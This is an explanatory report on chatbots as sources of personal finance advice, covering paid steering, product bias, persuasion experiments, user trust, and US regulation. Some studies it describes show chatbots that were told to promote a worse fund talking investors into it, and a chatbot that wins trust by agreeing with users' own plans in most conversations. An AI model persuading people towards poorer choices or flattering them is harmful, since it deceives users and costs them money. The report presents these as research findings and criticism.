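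Referral businesses can already reach people through ChatGPT. Intuit has put its Credit Karma and TurboTax apps inside ChatGPT to offer personalised recommendations that users can act on. Credit Karma makes much of its money from lenders when its users take out credit cards and loans. A user who moves from ChatGPT's explanation of credit cards to Credit Karma's suggestions may not notice that Credit Karma earns money from their choice. This doesn't mean that Credit Karma's recommendations are bad, or that ChatGPT's own answers favour its partners.

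OpenAI requires an advertiser that passes users on to another firm to disclose this before collecting their personal information, but doesn't require it to reveal the fee. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* also prohibit certain products that payment companies often restrict, including debt relief, credit repair, cheque cashing and cryptocurrency.

A chatbot could steer users more precisely when it has access to their accounts. OpenAI first offered account linking to Pro subscribers, but its *Finances in ChatGPT* now also lists Americans on the Free, Go and Plus plans. They can connect bank accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data between banks and apps, and credit reports through Experian. ChatGPT can't move money, trade or open accounts. OpenAI also states that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary (an adviser legally required to put the client's interests first). Perplexity began linking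 bank accounts through Plaid a day before OpenAI did, according to MobileMasr's *ChatGPT Finance*.

People on the Free and Go plans can link their financial accounts and also see ads. If they allow personalised ads, past chats and saved memories can influence which ones appear. OpenAI doesn't explain in its guide to linked accounts whether balances or saved financial details can also influence them. If they could, a lender's ad might appear just as someone was running out of money, even though OpenAI doesn't give advertisers access to conversations or memories. Users can avoid this risk by turning off personalisation or using a temporary chat, which shows no ads and has no access to linked accounts.

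### Commercial pages used as sources

The 2025 Which? test provides the clearest real example of a chatbot sending people towards poor-value financial services. When researchers asked AI tools how to check a tax code and claim a refund from HMRC, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to both the free government service and companies that charge for making the claim. Which? says such companies are notorious for high fees and spurious charges, and has seen reports that some submit fraudulent or deliberately incomplete claims. If a company kept 30% of a £500 refund, the user would lose £150 on a claim they could have made for free.

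This is evidence of a harmful result, but Which? doesn't report that any refund company paid OpenAI or Perplexity for it. Which? ran the test in September 2025, five months before OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT, so those ads can't explain ChatGPT's links. More likely, refund companies work hard to appear in web search results, and the chatbots used those results. Which? has seen ads for similarly overpriced visa services around ordinary search results.

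Proving that payment motivated a recommendation would require further evidence, such as a contract, a link with a code that earns the chatbot company commission, or a paired test in which a firm appeared more often after it started paying. The user who clicks loses the same amount either way, but the cause matters for the remedy, because a ban on paid placement wouldn't stop a chatbot from repeating an unpaid link to a bad company.

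Comparison websites can also skew which products a chatbot recommends. Many earn commission from the banks and brokers they review, so they have little reason to write about a good account that pays them nothing. When a chatbot summarises five such sites, their agreement may look independent even though all five left out the same account because it paid no commission.

### Familiar brands and assets

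Models also favour some investments when nobody has paid for the promotion. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven models to recommend stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings products and mixed portfolios. They gave each model 16,200 prompts, five times each, varying details such as budget, timeline and risk tolerance. The models consistently favoured certain investments, including Apple and Microsoft, even when the researchers added instructions meant to reduce the bias.

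The researchers measured this with the Gini index, which economists often use for inequality of income:

Gini index = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ ÷ (n × Σxᵢ)

Here n is the number of different products a model named, and xᵢ is the number of times it recommended the i-th one, ordered from least to most recommended. If a model recommends four funds equally often, the index is 0. If it recommends one of them 97 times and the others once each, the index is 0.72. The index averaged more than 0.9 across the seven models, and stock recommendations were the most concentrated.

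However, a model can score high without giving bad advice. Apple and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the world, so an ordinary index fund also puts far more money into them than into most other shares. A model can also score low while recommending very few products, because the formula ignores products that the model never mentions. If it recommended the same fund to everyone, it would score 0. It therefore helps to count the products each model names as well. Gemini 1.5 Flash named only 12 mutual funds in all its answers, compared with an average of 47 for the seven models.

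The harm depends on which product the chatbot keeps naming. A large, cheap index fund may be good advice, but a single company's shares are a riskier suggestion. If Apple's share price falls by 30%, someone with $10,000 in Apple loses $3,000, while someone with $10,000 in a fund that is 6% Apple loses $180 from that fall.

Zhi and colleagues also instructed the models to give only names and amounts, whereas an ordinary chatbot might have advised against picking individual shares. The newest model they tested dates from 2024, so the study is better evidence that the bias can arise than of how large it is now.

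### A firm's own assistant

A bank has an obvious reason to have its assistant recommend the bank's own products. Suppose a customer asks where to keep £20,000, and the assistant suggests the bank's account at 3.5% when a rival pays 4.5%. A customer who follows the suggestion earns £200 less interest a year. The answer may still be accurate. The bank may never have told the assistant to hide the rival, because it can leave other banks' accounts out of the information the assistant uses.

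Human staff who sell one company's products have the same limitation, and customers generally understand it. An assistant treats users fairly when it says it covers only its own bank's accounts. The danger is greater when it answers a general question narrowly. For example, it might answer "What should I do with my savings?" with a list of one bank's accounts, without mentioning that other banks offer accounts or that paying off a credit card might be better. There is little public evidence on how often banks' assistants do this.

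General-purpose chatbots can raise the same problem when their makers move into finance. Since September 2026, OpenAI has reserved the right to refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. It could refuse ads for a budgeting app that competes with its own finance feature. Publishers have often refused rivals' ads, but chatbot users may not realise that the chatbot's owner has a competing product.

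### Cheaper options left out

Omitting a product is the hardest kind of steering to notice, because users may not know the product exists. An omission may also be accidental. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, November 2026) lists 19 ways a recommendation can go wrong. For example, a model may misread what the user needs, add a requirement the user never mentioned, overlook a suitable product, wrongly rule it out, or rank it too low.

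Suppose a saver wants the best rate on money they may need at any time. A chatbot could fail to recommend the best account because it never found the account, because it treated the request as one for a fixed-term account, or because it listed the best account but recommended a better-known bank. A more complete database would fix only the first of these errors.

The researchers applied their framework to cars, laptops, headphones, software and computer hardware. The requests about the first three came from Reddit posts written in early 2019. One test covered 149 people who wanted a car with a particular type of transmission or drive, such as all-wheel drive. Of 3,129 answers from seven models, 356 met the requirement and 34 did not, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the rest did. They found no violations by GPT-5 or Claude Opus, but could check fewer than a fifth of those models'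 answers.

In another test, Llama-70B, an open model, listed 40 products for each request and then chose one. The researchers compared its lists and choices with products that people had mentioned in reply to the original Reddit posts. At least one of these products appeared in 95.5% of the laptop lists, but when one did, the model chose it only 47% of the time. For cars, the figures were 76.6% and 26.5%. The model's other choices may have been better, since Reddit users' suggestions aren't always sound, but a user shown only the final choice would not see the other products on the list.

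Hallak and colleagues also tested whether models would choose their own recommendations again. They showed each model the car it had recommended and one from the Reddit replies, without revealing which was which. Six models preferred the Reddit car in 1.9–6.5% of these comparisons, even when the researchers reversed the order. GPT-5.4 preferred the Reddit laptop 11% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 about 10%. A user who asks a chatbot to compare its recommendation with a specific alternative may therefore get a different answer, although the researchers didn't establish that the second choice was better.

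None of these tests involved financial products or payments from sellers. Some financial products would be easier to judge than cars, because two funds can hold the same shares and differ only in their fees. A user who has been offered a fund with a 1% fee can ask the chatbot for the cheapest fund that tracks the same index, then check the fee on the provider's website.

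## Are people better or worse off than with their other sources of advice?

Whether a chatbot's errors and biases leave someone worse off depends on what they would have done without it. In experiments, people are more likely to choose an investment when a chatbot recommends it, whether it is the better or the worse option. No study appears to have measured how much ordinary users have gained or lost overall from chatbots' advice.

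### What people would do without a chatbot

Most people would otherwise get no professional advice, since only 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice. Doing nothing can be expensive. Mills reports that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts in the UK. Someone with £10,000 at 1% who could get 3.5% elsewhere gives up £250 a year, so a chatbot could help them even if it missed the best rate.

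In a survey of 2,001 UK credit card holders by the lender Zable, 83% had sought financial guidance from unregulated sources, according to MoneyAge's *Most Brits follow online financial advice without checking risks, study finds*. That category combines social media, forums, podcasts, chatbots, friends and family, so the figure doesn't show which of these a chatbot would replace. In an FCA survey, more young investors trusted AI tools (56%) than social media influencers (29%). But there seems to be no good test of whether chatbots or influencers give more accurate advice, and chatbots that search the web sometimes draw on influencers' posts.

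*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) describes advice from human advisers as costly, biased and skewed towards the wealthy. Choukhmane and colleagues cite Mullainathan and co-authors (2012) as evidence of advisers' conflicts of interest and Linnainmaa and co-authors (2021) as evidence of low-quality advice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites Linnainmaa and co-authors to show that advisers may put their own money into the costly products they recommend. Such advisers may sincerely believe in these products, in which case disclosing a commission wouldn't correct their mistake.

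Human advisers may also tailor their advice less than people expect. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that they adapt portfolios to their clients only to a limited extent. Chatbots' heavy reliance on one answer about risk is still a fault, but it looks less serious when the comparison is with a typical adviser rather than an ideal one.

### Do people choose better investments with a chatbot?

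Greubel and colleagues ran the clearest comparison in April and May 2026. They had 2,300 people decide how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. Participants were paid according to how their investments performed, so a poor choice cost them real money. The value of each fund was:

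final value = (amount invested per period − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth

Market growth was the same for both funds, so the better choice depended only on the amount invested. Before market growth, someone investing 50 units per period gets 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 from Fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 from Fund B. Fund B is better for anyone investing 67 units or more per period. The researchers could therefore mark every choice right or wrong without knowing the person's attitude to risk, which is impossible for most investment decisions.

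Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Other investors first discussed the choice with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or with another person. The researchers told each chatbot to promote a randomly assigned fund, and paid each human adviser a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose a particular fund.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
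|---|---|---|
| Chatbot presented as neutral | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as a bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without professional experience | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbots were more persuasive than the amateur advisers in both directions. In a smaller test, people who said they worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbots' persuasiveness but didn't match it. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that a participant playing the bank could earn a bonus from their choice, but knowing this made no measurable difference to the chatbot's influence.

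An ordinary chatbot isn't normally instructed to promote one fund. Without such instructions, the same model identified the better fund for 99% of the 1,000 investment amounts the researchers tested. An impartial version would probably have helped most investors, although none of them used one. The researchers also gave the model the exact fees and the amount invested, whereas a chatbot in everyday use might overlook a fund or find an old fee. The stakes were also low, since the worse fund paid only about 2% less to someone investing 50 units.

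### How closely do people follow the advice?

People usually follow a chatbot's advice only partly. Choi and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio, chosen at random, that OpenAI models from 2024 had recommended.

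After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Of these, 95% moved towards the advice, making about half of the suggested change on average. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final choices. If one model recommended 80% in risky funds and another recommended 30%, their users might end up roughly 18 percentage points apart. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

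The aggressive advice led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, but it didn't detectably change their Sharpe ratio, which measures the extra return an investor expects for each unit of risk:

Sharpe ratio = (expected return − return on a safe investment) ÷ volatility

Everyone in the experiment received AI advice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without it. It did find that the amount of risk in someone's pension can depend on which model they ask.

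Human involvement may make people follow AI advice more closely. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with customers of a savings bank. Greubel and colleagues report that adding a human adviser made customers more willing to follow the AI's advice. That helps customers if the adviser catches mistakes, but could harm them if the adviser only makes a bad recommendation more convincing.

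### Can users tell good advice from bad?

A small experiment suggests that they often can't. For *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people at a university and had them play invented investors, such as a cautious person who wanted regular dividends. Participants described their preferences to a chatbot, discussed four companies' shares with it, and ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each.

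The researchers compared these rankings with an expert's, using a score that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. The average score was 0.11 when the chatbot didn't use the investor's preferences and 0.31 when it did. It rose to 0.48 when the chatbot had correctly identified more than half of the preferences, but fell to −0.23 when it hadn't. A chatbot that gets a user's preferences wrong could therefore lead them towards unsuitable shares.

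Participants barely noticed the difference, rating their trust in the chatbot's competence at 5.69 out of 7 whether or not it used their preferences, and their emotional trust at 5.1 and 5.2. They were more willing to use an outgoing chatbot than a careful, reserved one, although people who used the outgoing one ranked the shares less accurately (0.12 compared with 0.26). Only 31 people were in that comparison, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

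The experiment used Llama-3.1 8B, a small, old model, so current chatbots may misunderstand people less often. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the advice was better than none. The finding about trust may remain true for longer than the finding about accuracy, because better models don't necessarily make users better at spotting the remaining mistakes.

People with less financial knowledge may be especially easy to influence. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, which reports experiments on correcting money myths, participants with below-average financial sophistication found the chatbot more credible and changed their beliefs more. This helped them because the chatbot was arguing against a myth, but they might have been just as receptive if it had been wrong.

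Chatbots can also earn trust by agreeing with people. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, and others with another participant. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers. It supported the person's own plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that people can trust advice without acting on it, though giving to charity isn't an investment decision and the human advisers weren't experts.

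### What people believe about protection

Many users think they have legal protection that doesn't exist. The FCA's survey of 24 July 2026 covered 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Of these, 44% wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated. If AI advice went wrong, 32% wrongly expected compensation from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme or the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against financial firms. Although 73% said that AI can give inaccurate information, 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based only on AI.

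In its larger survey, in April 2026, the FCA asked 5,026 consumers what they could do if they got advice about investments from a tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini and something went wrong. The correct answer was that they would have no formal recourse.

| Group | Correct | Wrong | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consumers | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| People who had used AI | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| People who had used AI for personal finance or financial products | 39% | 41% | 20% |

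People who had used AI for their finances were about as likely as other consumers to know the correct answer, but almost twice as likely to believe they had protection when they didn't. Using chatbots may create this false impression, or people who already feel protected may be more willing to use them. The survey can't separate these explanations.

Checking AI's advice against other sources gives people some protection, but only if at least one source is right. Among people who had used AI when shopping for investments, 78% said they had compared its advice with other information, and 18% said they had followed its suggestion. The proportion who compared was lowest for credit cards, at 62%. These figures are self-reported. Among regular AI users, 39% of those who trusted it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them thought they could complain, compared with 18% of more sceptical users.

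### Has anyone measured real gains or losses?

The available figures on losses come from surveys. In a 2025 poll by Pearl.com, a company that offers professional services through AI, 20% of people said they had acted on financial advice from AI, and 19% reported losing at least $100 by following it, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025). The 19% may be a share of only those who took the advice, as the headline of Kessel (2025), *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost*, suggests. That would be about 4% of everyone in the poll. If the 19% instead refers to all respondents, almost everyone who followed AI advice lost money, which is hard to believe. Pearl.com let respondents decide what counted as bad advice and didn't ask how they had lost the money.

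Another survey, by Intuit Credit Karma, found that two-thirds of people who had used AI for financial advice had followed it, and that 80% of those said it had helped. Fortune (2025) reports that over half of the users also said they had made a poor financial decision or mistake because of it. Both can be true, since someone can save $1,000 by following one answer and lose $200 by following another. But without amounts, we can't tell whether people gained or lost overall.

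Users may never learn that they got bad advice. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* describes a hypothetical 63-year-old who asks a chatbot when to claim Social Security. The chatbot gives a confident answer but may ignore her spouse's age and poor health, which could change the best date to claim. Measuring her loss would require a record of the advice and of what she did, along with a good estimate of what she would have done otherwise.

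Researchers have measured a benefit from using language models for a related task, writing financial complaints, though this is very different from choosing a good pension. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) studied 1,134,512 complaints that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between 2015 and 2024. It estimated that using a language model raised the chance of a favourable result by 6.9 percentage points, with a statistical method meant to separate the model's effect from differences between the people who used one and those who didn't.

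There is also indirect evidence from the stock market. WashU Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes an apparent benefit to small investors that almost disappeared during ChatGPT outages. That drop makes it more likely that ChatGPT caused the benefit, but the result is about share trading, not users' overall finances.

A randomised trial could provide better evidence on behaviour. *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education* is the registration of a Stanford-led trial that adds AI tools to a college personal finance course and measures students' knowledge, decisions and financial behaviour. The trial runs until May 2027. Its structured tools may work better than a chatbot that people use alone, so even a good result wouldn't show whether ordinary users are better off.

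### Does wider access outweigh the risks?

The case for chatbots is that they offer mostly sound advice to people who would otherwise get none. Choukhmane and colleagues' simulated workers, for example, ended up with emergency savings and diversified investments. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, believes AI already has the financial knowledge to replace human advisers, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*. But he points out that it has no fiduciary duty and can't suffer for its mistakes as a human adviser can.

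Chatbots can also spread the same mistake much further than an adviser can. An adviser with 100 clients can give at most 100 of them an outdated tax rule. If ChatGPT gave it to 0.1% of the 200 million people who ask it about money each month, 200,000 people would be misinformed. But developers can also correct such an error for everyone at once, which is impossible with thousands of separate advisers. Mills warns that reliance on similar models could also lead many people to make the same financial move together. It is unclear how often this happens, and *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) describes AI's harmful effects on small investors as largely unexplored.

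The lack of recourse for bad chatbot advice matters most to people who would otherwise have used a regulated adviser. Someone who would have asked a friend or done nothing doesn't lose any right to compensation by asking a chatbot instead. Few people may be giving up advisers so far. *Got Money Questions?*, published by an American body that certifies financial planners, summarizes Jain (2026) as finding that AI use didn't replace human advisers. That body has an interest in the finding, and people's habits could change as chatbots improve.

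The argument for access is therefore strongest for simple decisions that people can reverse, such as moving savings to an account with a better rate, and much weaker for large, irreversible ones. If a retiree in England with no other income withdraws a £200,000 pension all at once, a quarter is normally tax-free, but the tax on the rest is more than £50,000. A regulated adviser would cost far less than that, and the retiree could seek compensation if the adviser had recommended the withdrawal without good reason.

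## How do US agencies treat financial guidance from a chatbot?

No US agency appears to have taken action against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot for giving inaccurate advice about money. Banks, brokers and registered advisers remain responsible for what they tell customers through a chatbot. It is unclear whether a company such as OpenAI needs to register when ChatGPT gives similar advice. The answer depends partly on the product, because one federal agency oversees investment advice, another oversees loans and bank accounts, and a third polices deception by most other companies.

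### The test for an investment adviser

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a person or company is an investment adviser if it is in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Securities include shares, bonds and funds. Advisers generally have to register with a state or with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. The Act doesn't cover advice about credit cards, budgets or ordinary savings accounts, so many questions people ask chatbots fall outside it.

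Suppose someone pays $20 a month for a general-purpose chatbot and writes, "I'm 61 and want to retire in four years. I have $300,000, and $240,000 of it is in Nvidia shares. What should I do?" The chatbot recommends selling half the shares and buying a bond fund. The recommendation is clearly advice about securities, but the developer could dispute whether the other two parts of the test are met.

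SEC staff defined compensation broadly in a 1987 interpretation that lawyers still use. They counted any economic benefit, including a single fee for several services or a payment from someone other than the client. The developer could argue that the $20 pays for a tool that also writes code and plans holidays, so nobody is paying for investment advice, but the staff's definition weakens that argument. Under the same definition, ad revenue from a free chatbot might also count as compensation.

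The staff also considered a company to be in the business of advising if it gave specific investment advice on more than rare occasions, even as a sideline. With 200 million people a month asking ChatGPT about money, such advice is unlikely to be rare. OpenAI can reply that it doesn't present ChatGPT as an adviser and tells users it isn't a fiduciary. That helps its case, but under the staff's approach a company can be in the advice business without calling itself an adviser. Courts don't have to follow the staff's interpretation.

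### The exclusion for publishers

The Act excludes publishers of any "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court explained the scope of this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm in 1981, after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money. Lowe kept selling investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him.

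All eight justices who took part sided with Lowe, but for two reasons. Five held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion. The newsletters contained Lowe's own commentary, not paid promotion, and he didn't time them to exploit particular market events. Most importantly, they were impersonal, since every subscriber got the same advice. The majority concluded that Congress mainly wanted to regulate personal advice.

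The other three justices thought Lowe was an adviser under the Act, but that banning the newsletters violated the constitutional right to free speech. Justice White, who wrote for them, distinguished between speaking to the public and personally handling a client's affairs.

A magazine article about the danger of owning too many shares in one company is plainly a publication. The chatbot's answer to the 61-year-old fits the exclusion less easily, because the chatbot wrote it for one reader, using that person's age, savings and plans. In *SEC v. Park* (2000), a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the SEC's case against Park, an internet stock-picker known as Tokyo Joe who sold subscriptions. It did so in part because the agency alleged that he had also given subscribers individual advice.

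A developer could respond that *Lowe* was about relationships of trust between people, whereas a chatbot is closer to a retirement calculator that anyone can use. Robo-advisers weaken this argument, because the SEC regulates the companies behind them as investment advisers even when clients never speak to a human. But those companies set out to manage people's investments, and OpenAI didn't build ChatGPT for that purpose.

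The developer's best argument may be free speech. The majority in *Lowe* interpreted the Act to avoid the constitutional question, and a court could do the same for a chatbot. The court might also hesitate to impose an adviser's duties on a company whenever one of its millions of users mentions a portfolio.

On balance, the wording of the Act and the reasoning in *Lowe* favour treating detailed, paid-for portfolio advice as regulated. A general answer to "What is a bond fund?" looks much more like publishing. No court appears to have applied the test to a general-purpose chatbot, so developers can't be sure how a court would rule in either case.

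The argument for registration is stronger if the chatbot also places trades. In 2006 the SEC brought a case against Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher. Brokers automatically carried out Weiss's recommendations in subscribers' accounts. The SEC found that Weiss had acted as an unregistered adviser, and the company settled.

### What binds advisers and brokers that use chatbots

A registered adviser has a fiduciary duty to its clients, whether its advice comes from a person or software. It must understand a client's objectives well enough to give advice in the client's best interest. It must also eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

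In 2017, SEC staff suggested that robo-advisers might meet this duty by checking whether their questionnaires collect enough information and considering how to deal with inconsistent answers. The same precautions would help with chatbots, which overreacted to changed answers about risk in Bakshi and colleagues' experiment.

The SEC has punished an adviser over the design of its automated service. In 2022, three Charles Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle charges about a robo-adviser that kept part of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab's bank earned money by lending this cash. The SEC found that Schwab had told clients it set the amount of cash through a disciplined investment process, although its own analysis showed that holding the cash would lower their returns under most market conditions. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings.

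Since June 2020, an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest, and not put their own interests first, when they recommend a security or an investment strategy. They must consider the risks, rewards and costs, disclose important facts about their relationship with the customer, and have written policies for dealing with conflicts of interest.

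The rule applies only to recommendations. A broker's chatbot can explain how bond funds work without triggering it, but telling a customer to sell half of their Nvidia shares would probably count as a recommendation. If the chatbot recommended an expensive fund over a cheaper one that tracks the same index, the broker would need a good reason other than a higher commission.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision, has its own rules requiring brokers' communications to be fair and balanced, and not false or misleading. In *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), FINRA reminded brokers that its existing rules apply to generative AI just as they do to other technology. In published answers to firms' questions, it adds that a broker is responsible for what its chatbot tells investors.

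How a broker must supervise a chatbot depends partly on how many people receive a message. FINRA treats a written message as a retail communication if it reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, and a senior employee generally has to approve it before it goes out. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the broker must supervise but usually needn't approve in advance. A chatbot's reply to one customer may therefore be correspondence, while a standard answer it gives to thousands may need approval.

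FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, covers newer risks, including invented information and AI agents that act beyond what the user intended. It suggests that firms test their systems, keep records of prompts and answers, and have people check the output. These suggestions don't create new rules, and FINRA has no authority over a chatbot developer that isn't a member.

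### The conflict-of-interest rule that the SEC withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive technology. Firms would have had to "eliminate or neutralize" the effect of any conflict that put their interests ahead of investors', as Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors’ AI Use* (2025) explains. For example, if a broker earned money from each trade and its app learned that certain messages made customers trade more often, the broker would have had to do more than disclose the conflict. Firms would also have needed written policies and records.

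Opponents argued that the rule would be expensive to follow, would discourage innovation, and defined technology broadly enough to cover an Excel spreadsheet. The last objection was strong, since a firm could have spent a lot of time documenting ordinary calculations that posed little danger. But narrowing the definition would have answered it without abandoning the stricter treatment of conflicts. At an SEC event on AI in March 2025, Commissioner Hester Peirce (2025) raised other concerns that apply to any rule on the subject, including how to keep it from quickly becoming outdated and how to avoid basing it on the worst cases of misuse.

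The SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others on 12 June 2025 (Swan and Appelman, 2025, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*). To regulate these conflicts in future, it will have to publish a new proposal and invite comments again. The withdrawal left the fiduciary duty and Regulation Best Interest in place. The proposed rule would have covered only brokers and advisers, so it wouldn't have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic unless they counted as one or the other.

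### What SEC officials have said since

SEC officials have since encouraged firms to use AI and have avoided new rules. On 3 February 2026, Brian Daly, who runs the division that oversees advisers and funds, described to the fund industry an AI agent that a fund company could train on its own documents to answer investors' questions about fees, strategies and conflicts. *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue* (Tunstall, 2026) quotes some of the legal questions he thought such a tool might raise, including "Would it require registration as an investment adviser?" Daly called the problems solvable but didn't answer that question.

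An agent that explains a fund's documents gives advice that is much less personal than a chatbot that tells someone which shares to sell. If the SEC official responsible for advisers considers registration an open question for the agent, it can hardly be settled for the chatbot. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports that Daly invited firms to propose pilot programmes or request no-action letters, in which SEC staff tell a company that they won't recommend enforcement if it does what it has described.

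SEC Chairman Paul Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. His statement about responsibility covers a broker that offers its own chatbot. It is less helpful when a customer connects another company's AI agent to a brokerage account, because the broker may say that the customer deployed the agent.

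House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) asked Atkins about that situation in a letter on 23 June 2026. They wrote that brokerage platforms had begun letting customers connect outside agents that could trade for them. In their disclaimers, the platforms said they didn't supervise or audit these agents and warned that the agents might misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information.

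The lawmakers asked 13 questions in the letter, including when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's own duties. They also asked whether the agent must act in the user's best interest, and whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on invented information or social media rumours. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn proposal.

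They requested answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026) reports no public response by 13 August, and none appears to have followed. The SEC may have replied privately. It had no legal obligation to answer, because the letter was a request from members of the minority party, not a subpoena.

In its examination priorities for the 2027 financial year, published on 23 October 2026, the SEC told firms that examiners would assess whether their use of AI was consistent with their existing duties. Randall (2026), in *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask*, notes that the document creates no new rules. Examiners visit registered firms, so these checks won't normally include the developer of a general-purpose chatbot.

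These documents differ in legal force, as the table shows.

| Document | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Investment Advisers Act, as interpreted in *Lowe* | Binds anyone who meets the definition |
| Regulation Best Interest | Binds brokers that make recommendations to retail customers |
| FINRA's rules | Bind its members |
| FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* | Explains existing rules but adds no new ones |
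| SEC staff's 1987 and 2017 guidance | Shows how staff interpret the law; courts can disagree |
| SEC examination priorities | Tell firms what examiners will look for; create no duties |
| Speeches by Atkins and Daly | The speakers' own views |
| 2023 proposal on conflicts | None |

Investor alerts warn the public but, like speeches, are not legally binding. The SEC's investor education office, FINRA and an association of state securities regulators issued one on AI and investment fraud in January 2024. It mostly describes scams but also warns investors against relying only on AI-generated information, which may be inaccurate or incomplete.

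### Advice about loans, cards and bank accounts

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has authority over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices by companies that provide consumer financial products and services. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company can act abusively by taking unreasonable advantage of people who don't understand a product or who reasonably rely on the company to act in their interests.

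If a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a transfer is free and the bank then charges $30, the CFPB could treat this as deception, even if nobody at the bank meant to mislead the customer. The bureau supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and smaller banks' regulators generally enforce the same law.

The CFPB might also have authority over a general-purpose chatbot. Congress let the bureau regulate "financial advisory services" to consumers on individual financial matters, and specifically mentioned credit counselling and help with managing debt. The law excludes publishers, but it excludes investment information and recommendations only when they aren't tailored to a particular consumer. Unlike the Investment Advisers Act, it doesn't require the company to receive compensation for the advice.

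If a user lists three debts and asks which to pay first, the chatbot's answer could count as a financial advisory service, even on a free plan. A developer would reply that it offers a general-purpose tool, not credit counselling, and that Congress had human counsellors in mind when it defined financial advisory services in 2010. The argument for coverage may be stronger once the developer adds a personal finance feature, as OpenAI did by letting users connect their bank accounts. The CFPB doesn't appear to have taken a position on this.

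*Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's best-known report on the subject, estimated in June 2023 that 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The bureau warned that banks could break the law if their chatbots gave wrong information or failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a charge. The report imposed no new duties, and most of the chatbots it covered were much simpler than today's. It is now mainly useful as a record of what the bureau's previous leaders cared about.

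The leaders who took over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025 have scaled back its oversight. In April they told staff to halve the number of examinations, concentrate on banks, and give priority to actual fraud with identifiable victims. In May the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a 2024 circular on product steering, which warned comparison websites that they could be acting abusively if they favoured financial products because the sellers paid them. The underlying law hasn't changed, but companies no longer have the bureau's explanation of how it applies to them.

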